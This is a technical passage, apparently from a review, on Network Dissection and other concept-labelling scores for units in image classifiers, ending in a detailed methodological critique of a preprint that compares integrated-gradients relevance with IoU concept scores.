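A concept score depends only on a unit's activity, so it needs different tests from a relevance score. Researchers have compared concept scores with human judgement, with responses to artificial images, and with units whose meaning is already known. Most of this work builds on Network Dissection.

### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection needs images labelled to show where each concept appears. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes Broden, a collection that merges five existing datasets. It has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels apply to individual pixels. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several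 labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each material appears in 1,703 images on average, while each scene appears in only 38.

The method labels a unit $k$ as follows:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the maps.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept masks, using interpolation to fill in the values between grid points.
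4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask $M_k(x)$, which is 1 where the activation reaches $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere.
5. Compare this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$ by computing the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Pick the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit gets that label and counts as a detector.

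The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, since not every image has labels of every kind. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with weak activations covers about as much area as one with the strongest activations in the layer. The concept score therefore does not depend on how strongly a unit responds, whereas most relevance scores do.

For example, suppose a collection has twelve images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 120,000 pixels in total. The unit's top 0.5% is then 600 pixels. The invented counts for the concept "boat" are:

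| Image | Active pixels | Boat pixels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 400 | 900 | 300 |
| Distant ferry | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Bridge | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine other images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 1,500 | 300 |

The union is $600 + 1{,}500 - 300 = 1{,}800$ pixels, so the IoU is $300/1{,}800 \approx 0.17$. The unit easily qualifies as a boat detector, although it misses the ferry and half of its active area lies outside any boat. The method adds up pixels across images before dividing, so images with large objects count for more. Averaging the separate IoUs of the first three images would give 0.10.

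The project website for *Network Dissection* shows "train" detectors from several scene classifiers, with an IoU of 0.293 for the best one in ResNet-152 and 0.126 for the best in VGG-16. The cut-off of 0.04 for counting a unit as a detector is a convention. Zhou and colleagues found that moving it changes the number of detectors in each network but not the order of the networks. The cut-off is therefore safe enough for comparing networks, but a unit just above it may differ little from one just below it.

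### The size of a concept limits its score

If a unit is active on a share $t$ of the pixels and a concept covers a share $p$, the highest possible IoU occurs when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(t, p)}{\max(t, p)}.$$

With $t = 0.005$, no unit can reach an IoU of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels. These limits are approximate because a unit may be more active than usual on the images used to score a given category.

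Suppose that 24,000 pixels in the twelve images above are white, including 540 of the unit's 600 active pixels. The IoU for "white" is $540/24{,}060 \approx 0.022$, so the unit gets the label "boat", although 90% of its active area is white and only 50% is boat. An average colour covers one eleventh of all pixels, so even a perfect colour detector could score no more than 0.055. The invented score of 0.25 for the sky unit in the "harbour" example was generous, since it would require sky to cover at most about 2% of the labelled area.

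By contrast, a rare concept can have a low IoU even when the neuron responds to most of its examples. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulate a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs and a concept that is present in 0.1%. The neuron is active on 90% of the concept's examples, but the IoU is only $0.0009/0.0501 \approx 0.018$, because nearly all the inputs that activate the neuron lack the concept.

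A high IoU can also be uninformative. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges by strength and labelled each range separately. In a scene classifier, the average IoU with human-drawn masks was 0.219 for the weakest range and 0.070 for the strongest. But the labels for the weakest range were often common concepts, such as "building", regardless of the unit. Weak activations presumably cover large areas, which overlap with any large, common object.

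These effects matter little when choosing between two labels of similar size for one unit, but they are a serious problem when comparing units. For example, a perfect detector of a common colour can score lower than a mediocre boat detector. Any correlation between relevance and concept scores requires such comparisons.

### Luck and human judgement

Because there are more than a thousand labels, a unit might match one by luck. Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. Each new unit is a weighted mixture of the old ones, and the layer keeps all its information. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. When they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

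Most of the matches therefore depend on the particular units the network learned, and neither chance nor the information in the layer can explain them. But some matches remain after the rotation, so a score above 0.04 does not prove that a unit is a specialised detector.

Zhou and colleagues also had paid raters judge the labels. The raters saw a phrase and fifteen images with a unit's active regions highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same kind of images.

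| AlexNet layer | Approval of human phrases | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, raters approved 75% of the method's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels. They approved 96% of the human-written phrases for texture units, so the patterns were recognisable and the automatic labels were at fault. These figures cover only units for which people had already found a valid description, so approval over all units would probably be lower. Some disagreements are not errors. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" while a person described it as "horizontal lines", and both descriptions seem reasonable.

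### Combining concepts with logic

A single label suits a unit that responds to one concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, also allow logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They combine the concept masks pixel by pixel and compute the IoU between the result and the unit's activation mask. Trying every formula would take too long, so they use beam search, which starts with the best single concepts, extends each with every other concept and logical operator, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

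In the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single-concept label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, so "bullring" alone had been a poor description of what the unit detects.

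A higher IoU is to be expected, because a longer formula has more freedom to fit the images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing labels on images not used to find them, which would show how much of the improvement comes from overfitting.

Mu and Andreas, who also relate IoU to the network's accuracy, inspected the formulas for 128 random units. They judged that 31% of the units were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 units fell into three groups:

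- In 50 units, the concepts had related names, such as different kinds of tower.
- In 28 units, the concepts looked alike but had unrelated names. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
- In 10 units, the formula narrowed one concept by excluding another.

Polysemantic units score low when matched to a single label, however precisely they respond. If a unit's active area consists of $m$ unrelated concepts of equal size, its IoU with any one of them is at most $1/m$. For example, a perfect detector of dogs and cars scores 0.5 for "dog". Joining the concepts with OR can raise the score to 1, but it also raises the score of the rail detector, which has a single visual meaning. IoU doesn't distinguish these cases, so Mu and Andreas had to look at the images.

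Units that respond to the absence of a concept, like those in *What is Missing?*, are even harder to match. Suppose a unit is active wherever there is no snow, and snow covers 2% of the pixels. The mask for "NOT snow" covers the other 98%, so the unit's top 0.5% can have an IoU of at most $0.005/0.98 \approx 0.005$ with it, which is far below the cut-off even though the formula is correct.

In the earlier example of a neuron that responds to boats without snow, adding "NOT snow" to the label "boat" raises IoU only slightly. If boats without snow make up 90% of all boat pixels, "boat AND NOT snow" can score 1.0, but "boat" alone already scores 0.9.

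### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards combinations that look weak early on. Three operators and Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts give about 15 billion formulas of three concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes a search that provably finds the best formula of the permitted length and form without checking them all. It counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, and uses the counts to calculate the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It discards a partial formula if that highest IoU is below a score that another formula is sure to achieve.

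| Network | Units where beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU with beam search, where the two differ | Average IoU of the best formula, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in IoU are small, so imperfect search explains very little of why most concept scores are low. The two searches can also give different labels with the same IoU. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These score the same because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, which nobody has tested.

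The optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, roughly as long as Mu and Andreas's original search. A faster beam search took about two minutes. The gain in IoU hardly seems worth the extra time when comparing scores across a whole layer. The optimal search also guarantees only the largest overlap with the available labels, so it can't identify a concept that has no label, such as "vertical rails".

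### Replacing human masks with models

Human annotation is slow, and it limits the method to collections that already have masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) instead use an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which outlines whatever the user names in text, so the user can add a missing concept without drawing new masks.

One comparison on a ResNet-18 scene classifier used both model-generated and human masks to label units. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model-generated masks and 0.070 with the human ones. Each figure appears to measure overlap with the same masks that produced the labels, so the difference doesn't mean that the model-generated masks give better labels. The concepts in the formulas from the two kinds of mask agreed 91% of the time in the second-weakest activation range but only 56% in the strongest. Some disagreements were minor, such as "CD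 player" and "video player", but the model that generated the masks also mistook tall tanks for arcade machines. Network Dissection takes its label from the strongest activations, where the choice of masks matters most.

The choice of images can matter even more. La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. When they used human-made masks from a general collection of scenes, one of the best matches was "pool table". Its IoU of 0.328 is very high by the usual standards, but pool tables have nothing to do with the network's task. When they instead applied the segmentation model to bird photographs, the labels were for species, colours and body parts.

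In one study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in each label were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). For the bird network, the average was 4.30 with the segmentation model and 1.51 with masks from the scene collection. For the scene classifier, where suitable human masks existed, the averages were much closer, at 3.34 and 3.13. A high IoU shows that a unit separates certain regions in the chosen pictures, but the unit may not detect the same thing in the images the network was built for.

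Other methods don't need concept masks. CLIP-Dissect uses the image-text model CLIP to find the words that best fit the images on which a unit is most active. The words can come from a long general list. INVERT searches for the concept whose images the unit best separates from all others, so it needs labels only for whole images. MILAN uses a model that turns images into text to produce a free-form description. The CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scores don't depend on where in the image the unit is active, so they are not interchangeable with IoU. For example, a unit that responds to the water around boats could be labeled "boat" based on whole images, whereas pixel masks would show that it is active on the water.

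### Testing labels with generated images

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) developed an early automatic test for comparing such methods. They generate images from a unit's label, show them to the network, and compare the unit's average activation on each one with its activation on ordinary control images. One score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image does. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one.

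As a check, they tested output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 hidden units in each of six networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN is at a disadvantage because some of its labels, such as "white areas", are hard for an image generator to depict.

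Scores were generally lower for units in earlier layers, which agrees with the human ratings of Network Dissection. Simple visual patterns are often hard to put into words, so a low concept score in an early layer may reflect the limits of the vocabulary rather than a lack of structure in the unit.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A test can separate correct labels from random ones but still miss subtler mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet".

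| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU gives "pet" as the right label. The first measure doesn't distinguish it from the broader "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish it from the narrower "dog".

They turned this idea into two tests for 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, as if the concept were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, as if the concept were too broad. Either change should lower the score of a good label. The tests covered eight settings with image and language models, and the table shows the average share of units for which the score fell noticeably.

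| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five measures clearly passed both tests: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1-score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Most failures occurred because the measures handle rare concepts badly. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, for example, a label that fits 90% of a rare concept's examples has an accuracy of 95.1%. A label for an equally rare concept that never activates the neuron would still have an accuracy of 94.9%, because both labels are correct for the many inputs where their concepts are absent and the neuron is inactive.

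IoU has a similar weakness for very large concepts. In the boat example, evenly deleting half of the "boat" labels would lower the IoU from 0.17 to 0.125. Doing the same for "white" would lower it only from 0.0224 to 0.0219, since the overlap and the union both shrink by nearly half. This may be one reason IoU did not react for every unit in the missing-labels test.

The tests also show a weakness in CoSy. Suppose a unit responds to all cats and its label is "black cat". Every generated image shows a black cat and activates the unit, so the label scores very well despite being too narrow. Other cats are too rare among the control images to lower the score much. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated images always have this problem, because they leave out the other things the unit responds to.

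A further experiment tested the measures on neurons whose correct concept is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Each measure was used to score every pairing of neuron and label, and was then rated on how consistently the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, Pearson correlation averaged 0.877, IoU averaged 0.814, and the share of active inputs that fit the label averaged 0.672. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU reduces each one to active or inactive.

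IoU therefore seems a reasonable measure, though not the best available. However, this experiment used the settings that worked best for each measure on a small sample of neurons. Network Dissection uses the same 0.5% threshold for every unit, so its scores may be less reliable than these results suggest.

### Looking beyond the strongest activations

A label based on a unit's strongest activations may not describe its weaker ones. Suppose the top 0.5% of a unit's activations all occur on dogs, but it also responds moderately to cats and horses. Network Dissection would label it "dog", and human raters who saw only the top images would agree. Kopf and colleagues object to studies based only on the top images because these images show only one extreme of a unit's behaviour. The problem also matters for relevance, since a prediction about a horse may depend on the moderate activations.

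Mixing in random images helps only if they make up enough of the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on samples in which half the images came from the top activations and half were random. The share of units that reacted to extra labels fell from 99.9% to 60.3%, because samples with so many top images contain few examples of the concept that fail to activate the unit.

A crowdsourced comparison at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference used a broader sample, comparing labels from five methods for 100 random units in a late layer of ResNet-50. Three raters judged each of 180 images per label. The image sampling favoured images likely to be informative, and the analysis corrected for this. Each label's score was the correlation between the unit's activation and the raters' judgements of whether the concept was present.

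The average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 when a text-image model supplied a starting estimate that the ratings then adjusted, and from 0.09 to 0.13 without that estimate. The values depended on how the ratings were combined, but the ranking of the methods was fairly consistent. Even a correlation of 0.18 means the label accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater mistakes probably lowered the correlations somewhat, but a short label that fits the top images well may still describe very little of what a typical unit does.

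### How much the scores depend on the sample

Every concept score is an estimate from a limited set of pictures. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on the error. Let $C$ be the list of candidate concepts and $n_c$ the number of independent images in which the unit is active or concept $c$ is present. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in IoU for every concept on the list is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n_c}}.$$

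(The paper's table defines the denominator's terms as fractions, but the bound needs counts.) A longer list raises the bound slightly because more wrong labels could fit by luck.

With 1,197 concepts, $\delta = 0.05$ and 300 such images, the bound is 0.13, more than three times the cut-off of 0.04. Lowering it to 0.02 would take about 13,500 images. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the real errors are probably much smaller. Counting pixels instead of images would give a much smaller bound, but it would not be valid because neighbouring pixels are not independent. Many scene labels in Broden have only a few dozen examples, so small differences in IoU between them are not very reliable.

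Yan and colleagues also propose assessing stability directly by repeating the labelling on many random resamples of the images. Each unit then receives a set of plausible labels, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the true one. This is more informative than a single label, particularly when a unit's top two or three concepts score almost the same. But resampling one collection can't reveal a problem like the bird network's pool tables, because every resample contains the same kinds of picture.

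Random errors in concept scores also weaken any correlation with relevance scores. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1 q_2},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variation in each score that are not due to error. For example, if these are 0.5 for the concept scores and 0.8 for the relevance scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38. The effect of concept size is different, because it is systematic and can push the correlation in either direction. If the most relevant units in a layer happen to detect very large things such as sky, their low IoUs could make relevance and concept scores look opposed even when every one of those units is an excellent detector.

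## A direct comparison of integrated gradients and concept scores in three networks

Islam and Tushar appear to be the only researchers who have computed both an integrated-gradients score and a concept score for every convolutional unit of several standard classifiers and reported how closely the two agree. They conclude that the scores agree almost completely. Their evidence is a table of three percentages, but the preprint leaves out a definition needed to interpret them. Depending on that definition, the percentages could be consistent with near-perfect agreement or with no agreement beyond chance.

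Islam and Tushar posted a first version in January 2021 and a second in November, neither peer reviewed. The January version contains all the following results.

### How they scored the units

They used AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 from the PyTorch software library, already trained on ImageNet. Their concept score is the IoU from Network Dissection, with two changes. They dropped Broden's scene and texture labels, which apply to whole images, and kept 861 concepts: 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials and 11 colours. They also recorded the three highest-scoring concepts for each unit instead of one.

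For the relevance score, they took Broden images of a class and computed a map of integrated gradients for each unit. They removed the signs, enlarged the map to the size of the object's mask, and added up the values inside the mask. In symbols, the relevance of unit $i$ to class $c$ is

$$R_{i,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{p} M_n(p)\,\big|G_{i,c}(x_n)\big|(p),$$

where $M_n$ is 1 on the object in image $x_n$ and 0 elsewhere, $|G_{i,c}|$ is the enlarged map of absolute values, and $N$ is the number of images.

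The text does not give the baseline or the number of steps. It also doesn't specify whether the scores are conductances or come from integrating gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer. The output is the class probability, which also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

The comparison covers ten classes: bench, sea, boat, refrigerator, lamp, lighthouse, bus, bottle, vase and cat. Islam and Tushar say all ten appear in both Broden and ImageNet. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several kinds of cat and boat and no general class for either, and the preprint doesn't explain how they combined the narrower classes.

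Some of the concept labels were clearly wrong. In AlexNet's first layer, more units matched objects and parts than colours, which is odd for a layer whose units each take input from only a few pixels. One of them, unit 41, scored highest for "water", but its activation maps show that it responds to a particular shade of blue in both sky and water. Islam and Tushar attribute this to Broden having only eleven colour names. The mask for "blue" covers every shade, so a unit that detects one shade overlaps with only a small part of it. Dropping the texture labels probably made the labelling worse, since a unit that detects stripes had to match an object, part, material or colour instead.

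### Three percentages without a definition

Islam and Tushar asked whether the units with a high IoU for a class also have high relevance to it. They compared the locations of the selected units in each layer and averaged an "error" over all layers and all ten classes.

| Network | Mean error | Deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.56% | ±2.68% |
| VGG11 | 6.21% | ±1.96% |
| ResNet18 | 9.58% | ±5.11% |

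From these figures they conclude that both methods found "almost same set of neurons as important for a given class". In their closing section, they mention a positive correlation but give no coefficient.

The preprint doesn't define the error, say how many units counted as important, or give the error for two unrelated sets of units. Without a definition, the percentages are hard to interpret, because a low error is easy to get when most units are on neither list. Islam's GitHub page (niazoys) lists a public repository for the project, and the script that produced the table would show how the error was calculated.

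Suppose each method picks $k$ units from a layer of $n$. If the two lists are unrelated, they share $k^2/n$ units on average. The expected share of the layer's units that appear on exactly one list is

$$\frac{2k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Two random lists of 10 units from a layer of 256 share 0.39 units on average and differ on 7.5% of the layer. Two lists with no units in common differ on only 7.8%, because the 236 units on neither list count as agreement. AlexNet's reported error of 7.56% falls between these two values.

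This is only an illustration, since the error may measure something else. The table compares three possible definitions, again for lists of 10 units out of 256.

| Possible meaning of "error" | What 7.56% would mean | Expected error for unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each list missing from the other list | More than nine in ten listed units are shared | 96% |
| Share of all units that appear on exactly one list | No agreement beyond chance | 7.5% |
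| Average difference between scores scaled from 0 to 1 | Depends on how the scores are spread | 6.4%, if ten units score 0.9 and the rest 0.05 |

The differences between the three networks don't help to choose between these definitions. Suppose each list contains seven random units per layer and the error is the share of units on exactly one list. Averaged over the layers of PyTorch's versions of the networks, the error would be 8.1% for AlexNet, 6.4% for VGG11 and 10.0% for ResNet18, close to the reported values and in the same order. ResNet18 has the highest error because it has many narrow layers, in which seven units make up a larger share. However, this calculation gives a standard deviation across layers of nearly 6 percentage points for AlexNet and VGG11, far more than the preprint reports. The actual calculation was therefore probably different, but the reported averages are still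 weak evidence because random lists can give similar ones.

### Chance levels in other comparisons of rankings

The number of units that two lists share is easier to interpret than the error. Two lists of 10 units drawn at random from 256 would share no units 67% of the time, one unit 28% of the time and two units 5% of the time. They would share three or more only about 0.5% of the time, so three shared units in a single layer would be evidence of a relationship. The three networks together have 30 convolutional layers, not counting those on ResNet18's shortcuts, so ten classes give 300 comparisons. If every layer had 256 units, one or two of these comparisons would reach three shared units by chance.

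Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, rank the individual weights of image classifiers by size and, separately, by how much accuracy changes when a weight is set to zero. They report that the top tenths of the two rankings overlap by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Comparing the overlap with chance shows that large weights are more likely than others to be important, even though most of the top tenth by size are not in the top tenth by importance.

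Chance levels are also easy to get wrong. For lower parts of the ranking, Chen and colleagues divide the growth in the overlap by the number of weights added to each list. They give the chance value as roughly $N_m/N$, where $N_m$ is the number of weights in the first $m$ intervals and $N$ is the total. The correct value for their formula is $(N_m + N_{m-1})/N$, because a new match can involve a weight that was already on one of the lists. The two are equal only for the top interval.

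*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compared six ways of finding the neurons in language models that match a concept such as a part of speech. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers of 768 and measured the overlap between the lists as IoU. A random ranking had an average IoU of 0.021 with the other rankings, close to the 0.020 that the formula for random lists predicts.

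Fan and colleagues also found that two rankings based directly on activations shared at most 30% of their top neurons. One used IoU, and the other used the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the concept and on other words. They suspect that IoU sometimes picks neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold whatever the word is. If two concept measures can agree this little, near-identical lists from a concept measure and a relevance measure would be surprising. Language models may behave differently from image classifiers, but this result is a reason to doubt the most favourable reading of the 7.56%.

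### Agreement built into the scores

Even a real overlap above chance would not show that the network relies on the concepts, because the two scores use the same images and object masks, and taking absolute values removes most of the difference between relevance and activity.

To see this, suppose the network is linear above the layer and the baseline activation is zero. If unit $i$ has weight $w_i$ to the class and activation $h_i(p)$ at position $p$, its relevance in the preprint's sense is proportional to

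$$|w_i| \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{object}} h_i(p).$$

Reversing the sign of every weight to "boat" would make the network give its lowest boat scores to the pictures that used to receive the highest, but it would change neither the relevance scores nor the IoUs. Even a perfect correlation between relevance scores and IoUs therefore can't show whether a network uses its boat detectors correctly or backwards.

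The sum, $A_i$, is the unit's activity on the object, and IoU also tends to rise with that activity, so the two scores would correlate even if the weights were random. Suppose that $\log A_i$ and $\log|w_i|$ are independent and have equal variance across units. If IoU were proportional to $A_i$, the correlation between log relevance and log IoU would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, even though the upper layers' weights would be unrelated to how well units match the concept. The real figure would be lower, because IoU doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds above its threshold and is reduced by activity outside the object.

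The masks also remove cases where the scores should disagree. For example, a unit might respond to the water around boats and strongly support the class "boat". Its IoU with "boat" would be low and its total relevance high. But it would barely activate inside the boat's mask, so its relevance in the preprint would also be low. The comparison would count the two scores as agreeing, even though the network is clearly relying on something other than the named object.

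Using the same images for both scores can also inflate the correlation between them. If the collection happens to contain many red buses, a unit that responds to red will have too high an IoU for "bus" and probably too much relevance as well. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, but errors that affect both scores in the same direction can strengthen it.

Islam and Tushar acknowledge that relevance grows with object size, because they add up all the pixels in the mask. This mainly affects comparisons between classes, since all units have the same masks for any one class. They also compare the total relevance of different layers and conclude that some layers matter more for certain classes, such as the third and fourth layers of AlexNet for "cat". This doesn't follow, because every route to the output in AlexNet and VGG11 passes through every convolutional layer, so complete, signed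 scores have the same total in each layer. The differences must come from taking absolute values, applying the masks, enlarging maps of different sizes, or numerical error.

### What the ablation appendix shows

The preprint also tests the relevance scores by switching off units. For each class, Islam and Tushar removed the 1%, 2% or 3% of units with the highest or lowest relevance in every convolutional layer except the first and last, then measured performance on ImageNet images of that class. In PyTorch's versions of the networks, 3% is about 25 units in total in AlexNet, 65 in VGG11 and 100 in ResNet18.

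For AlexNet on "refrigerator", performance fell from 71.32% to 32.78% without the top 3% of units, but only to 70.38% without the bottom 3%. Across the appendix, removing the top 3% lowered performance more than removing the bottom 3% in 28 of the 30 combinations of network and class. The same was true in 25 combinations at 1% and 26 at 2%. The next table gives the average fall over the ten classes, calculated from the appendix.

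| Network | Average fall without top 3% | Average fall without bottom 3% |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.1 points | 2.7 points |
| VGG11 | 18.3 points | 3.1 points |
| ResNet18 | 42.2 points | 16.7 points |
| ResNet18, excluding "sea" and "vase" | 44.1 points | 23.0 points |

The relevance scores clearly carry some information about which units matter, but the lowest-ranked units are barely active on the object or have almost no effect on the output. Nearly any sensible score would pick units that matter more than these. The appendix also lacks a random control. Chen and colleagues included one when they changed the largest tenth of a network's weights. Certain operations on those weights reduced accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for randomly chosen weights. Ranking units by mean activation would be another useful control, since the relevance formula depends heavily on activity.

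Islam and Tushar describe the damage from removing the bottom units as negligible. That is roughly true for AlexNet and VGG11 but not for ResNet18. Without the bottom 3% of its units, ResNet18 fell from 71.87% to 28.85% on "cat", from 78.36% to 31.34% on "refrigerator" and from 88.35% to 43.52% on "boat". So either the ranking missed important units or the removal method itself caused damage. The masks could explain why the ranking missed units, because a unit that responds to the background would rank low.

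Batch normalisation could explain the second possibility. This step follows each convolution in ResNet18 but is absent from AlexNet and the standard VGG11. It subtracts a stored average from a unit's output, then rescales and shifts the result. If a unit's output is set to zero before this step, the next layer can receive a constant signal it never receives in normal use. Removing a unit that has no effect on the prediction could therefore still disrupt the network. The preprint doesn't state whether the units were switched off before or after this step.

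The result for "lamp" is even stranger. ResNet18 improved from 35.64% to 60.28% without its top 3% of units and fell to 17.99% without its bottom 3%. It also improved without the top 1% and the top 2%, so a single misprint doesn't explain the result. The cause may be the ranking by absolute value, which places a unit that strongly opposes "lamp" as high as one that strongly supports it. Alternatively, the network may have started to label many kinds of images as lamps once the units were removed.

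Ranking units by absolute value also undermines one of the preprint's interpretations. This ranking puts units with strong effects, including negative ones, at the top and units with small effects in either direction at the bottom. Yet when Islam and Tushar removed the bottom units and performance on "vase" rose in all three networks, they inferred that these units had been harmful. The inference would make sense with signed scores. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that removing filters with negative relevance usually raises the network's confidence in the class.

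A more basic problem is that all seven ResNet18 values for "vase" have the same decimals as the corresponding values for "sea".

| ResNet18 | Sea | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 53.28 | 43.28 |
| Without top 1% | 19.77 | 19.77 |
| Without top 2% | 10.72 | 6.72 |
| Without top 3% | 25.60 | 1.60 |
| Without bottom 1% | 50.37 | 60.37 |
| Without bottom 2% | 69.77 | 69.77 |
| Without bottom 3% | 41.66 | 71.66 |

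Seven such matches are almost certainly not a coincidence. A copying or editing error seems likely, and the table doesn't show which column is correct, if either is. This matters because ResNet18 has by far the largest improvement on "vase", from 43.28% to 71.66%. Removing the bottom 3% improves AlexNet and VGG11 by only 1.1 and 2.4 points. With 1,200 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these gains could be noise.

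The number of test images is also unclear. The preprint says 1,200 per class, but then every accuracy would be a multiple of one twelfth of a percentage point, and many, such as 62.21, are not. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the networks had presumably been trained on most of the test images.

More importantly, Islam and Tushar never removed units in order of IoU, so their experiment tests only one of the two rankings and can't show whether the other would have found the same units. They also measured performance on one class after removing units selected for another, which could show whether the selected units are specific to a class. The results showed no obvious pattern for "lamp" and "cat", but for "bus" and "boat" they resembled the results of removing a class's own units. Islam and Tushar suggest that these classes share features, but the ranking may instead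 partly pick units that matter for almost any class.

### How to make the comparison informative

A better study would compare the rankings of all units in a layer, which avoids having to choose a list length. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s positions in the two rankings and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

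In the "harbour" example, the four units rank ripple, boat, sky, snow by relevance and sky, boat, snow, ripple by concept score. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = -0.4$. Taking absolute values moves the snow unit above the sky unit in relevance and changes $\rho$ to $-0.8$. Removing the signs can therefore change the result considerably, and can make the two rankings agree less.

The correlation should be calculated separately for each layer. Deeper layers tend to have higher IoUs for objects, and their relevance scores may also be larger, for example because layers differ in their number of units or map size. Combining units from different layers could then produce a positive correlation even if there is none within any layer. It is also best to analyse one class at a time, using the IoU for that class's own concept. All units are then compared with the same mask, so differences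 in concept size can't give some units higher IoUs.

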